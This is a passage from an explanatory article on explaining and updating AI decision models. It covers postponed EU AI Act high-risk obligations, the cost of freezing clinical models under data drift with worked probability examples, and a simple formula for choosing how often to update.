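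Most of the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). High-risk systems built into products have until 2 August 2028. According to the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), technical standards and national arrangements for assessment were late.

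It is less clear when the right in Article 86 begins. Before the amendment, Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), gave the date as 2 August 2026. Steptoe notes that dates the amendment doesn't address stay the same, so the right may already apply. But a customer who relied on it in late 2026 could face a dispute over whether a right that covers only high-risk systems can take effect before most of the duties for those systems.

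### The cost of freezing

A frozen model's explanations stay true, but its predictions may become less accurate as the data drift. In Hatherley's example, a celebrity is diagnosed with a rare condition, and many more people then ask their doctors about it. This is label shift in the opposite direction from the bad winter for pneumonia. Suppose one symptom is four times as common among patients with the condition as among the rest. If many healthy people come forward and the share of tested patients who have the condition falls from 10% to 2%, the chance that a patient with the symptom has it falls from 31% to about 8%. A frozen model's estimate stays at 31%, which is now far too high, although it is still correct to explain that the symptom raised the estimate.

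In this case, if the symptom is still four times as common among patients with the condition as among those without it, the developer can update the model by lowering one constant and leaving every multiplier unchanged. The feature attributions for the score, before the model converts it into a probability, stay the same. This update isn't enough for concept drift, which requires changing the multipliers.

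The harm from freezing a model varies widely. The power-plant model that Ashraf and colleagues studied needed an update within about three months. Drift in Dasari's fraud data did no consistent harm, and two of the eight heating models in Munich were better left unchanged.

Many developers compromise by freezing each version for a while. We can estimate how long with a simple calculation. Suppose drift adds *a* errors to the weekly total for every week since the last update, and each update causes *K* errors while people get used to it. If *T* is the number of weeks between updates, the average number of extra errors per week is about

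aT/2 + K/T

This is lowest at T = √(2K/a). If *a* is 2 and *K* is 100, the best interval is 10 weeks. Better update cards or a higher compatibility score would lower *K* and so shorten the best interval, to 5 weeks if *K* fell to 25. Real drift is seldom this steady, and a sudden change such as a new strain of a disease may justify an immediate update.

Hatherley concludes that until the remedies improve, interpretable models may often be the best choice for high-stakes decisions. Developers deliberately keep these models simple enough for users to follow. Critics say they may be less accurate, though researchers dispute how often this is true. A small loss of accuracy could be worth accepting if it helps doctors adjust to updates. The hospital would still have to tell its doctors about each change, but with the three-multiplier pneumonia formula, it could do so in one line, such as "The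 multiplier for oxygen is now 0.3 instead of 0.5."
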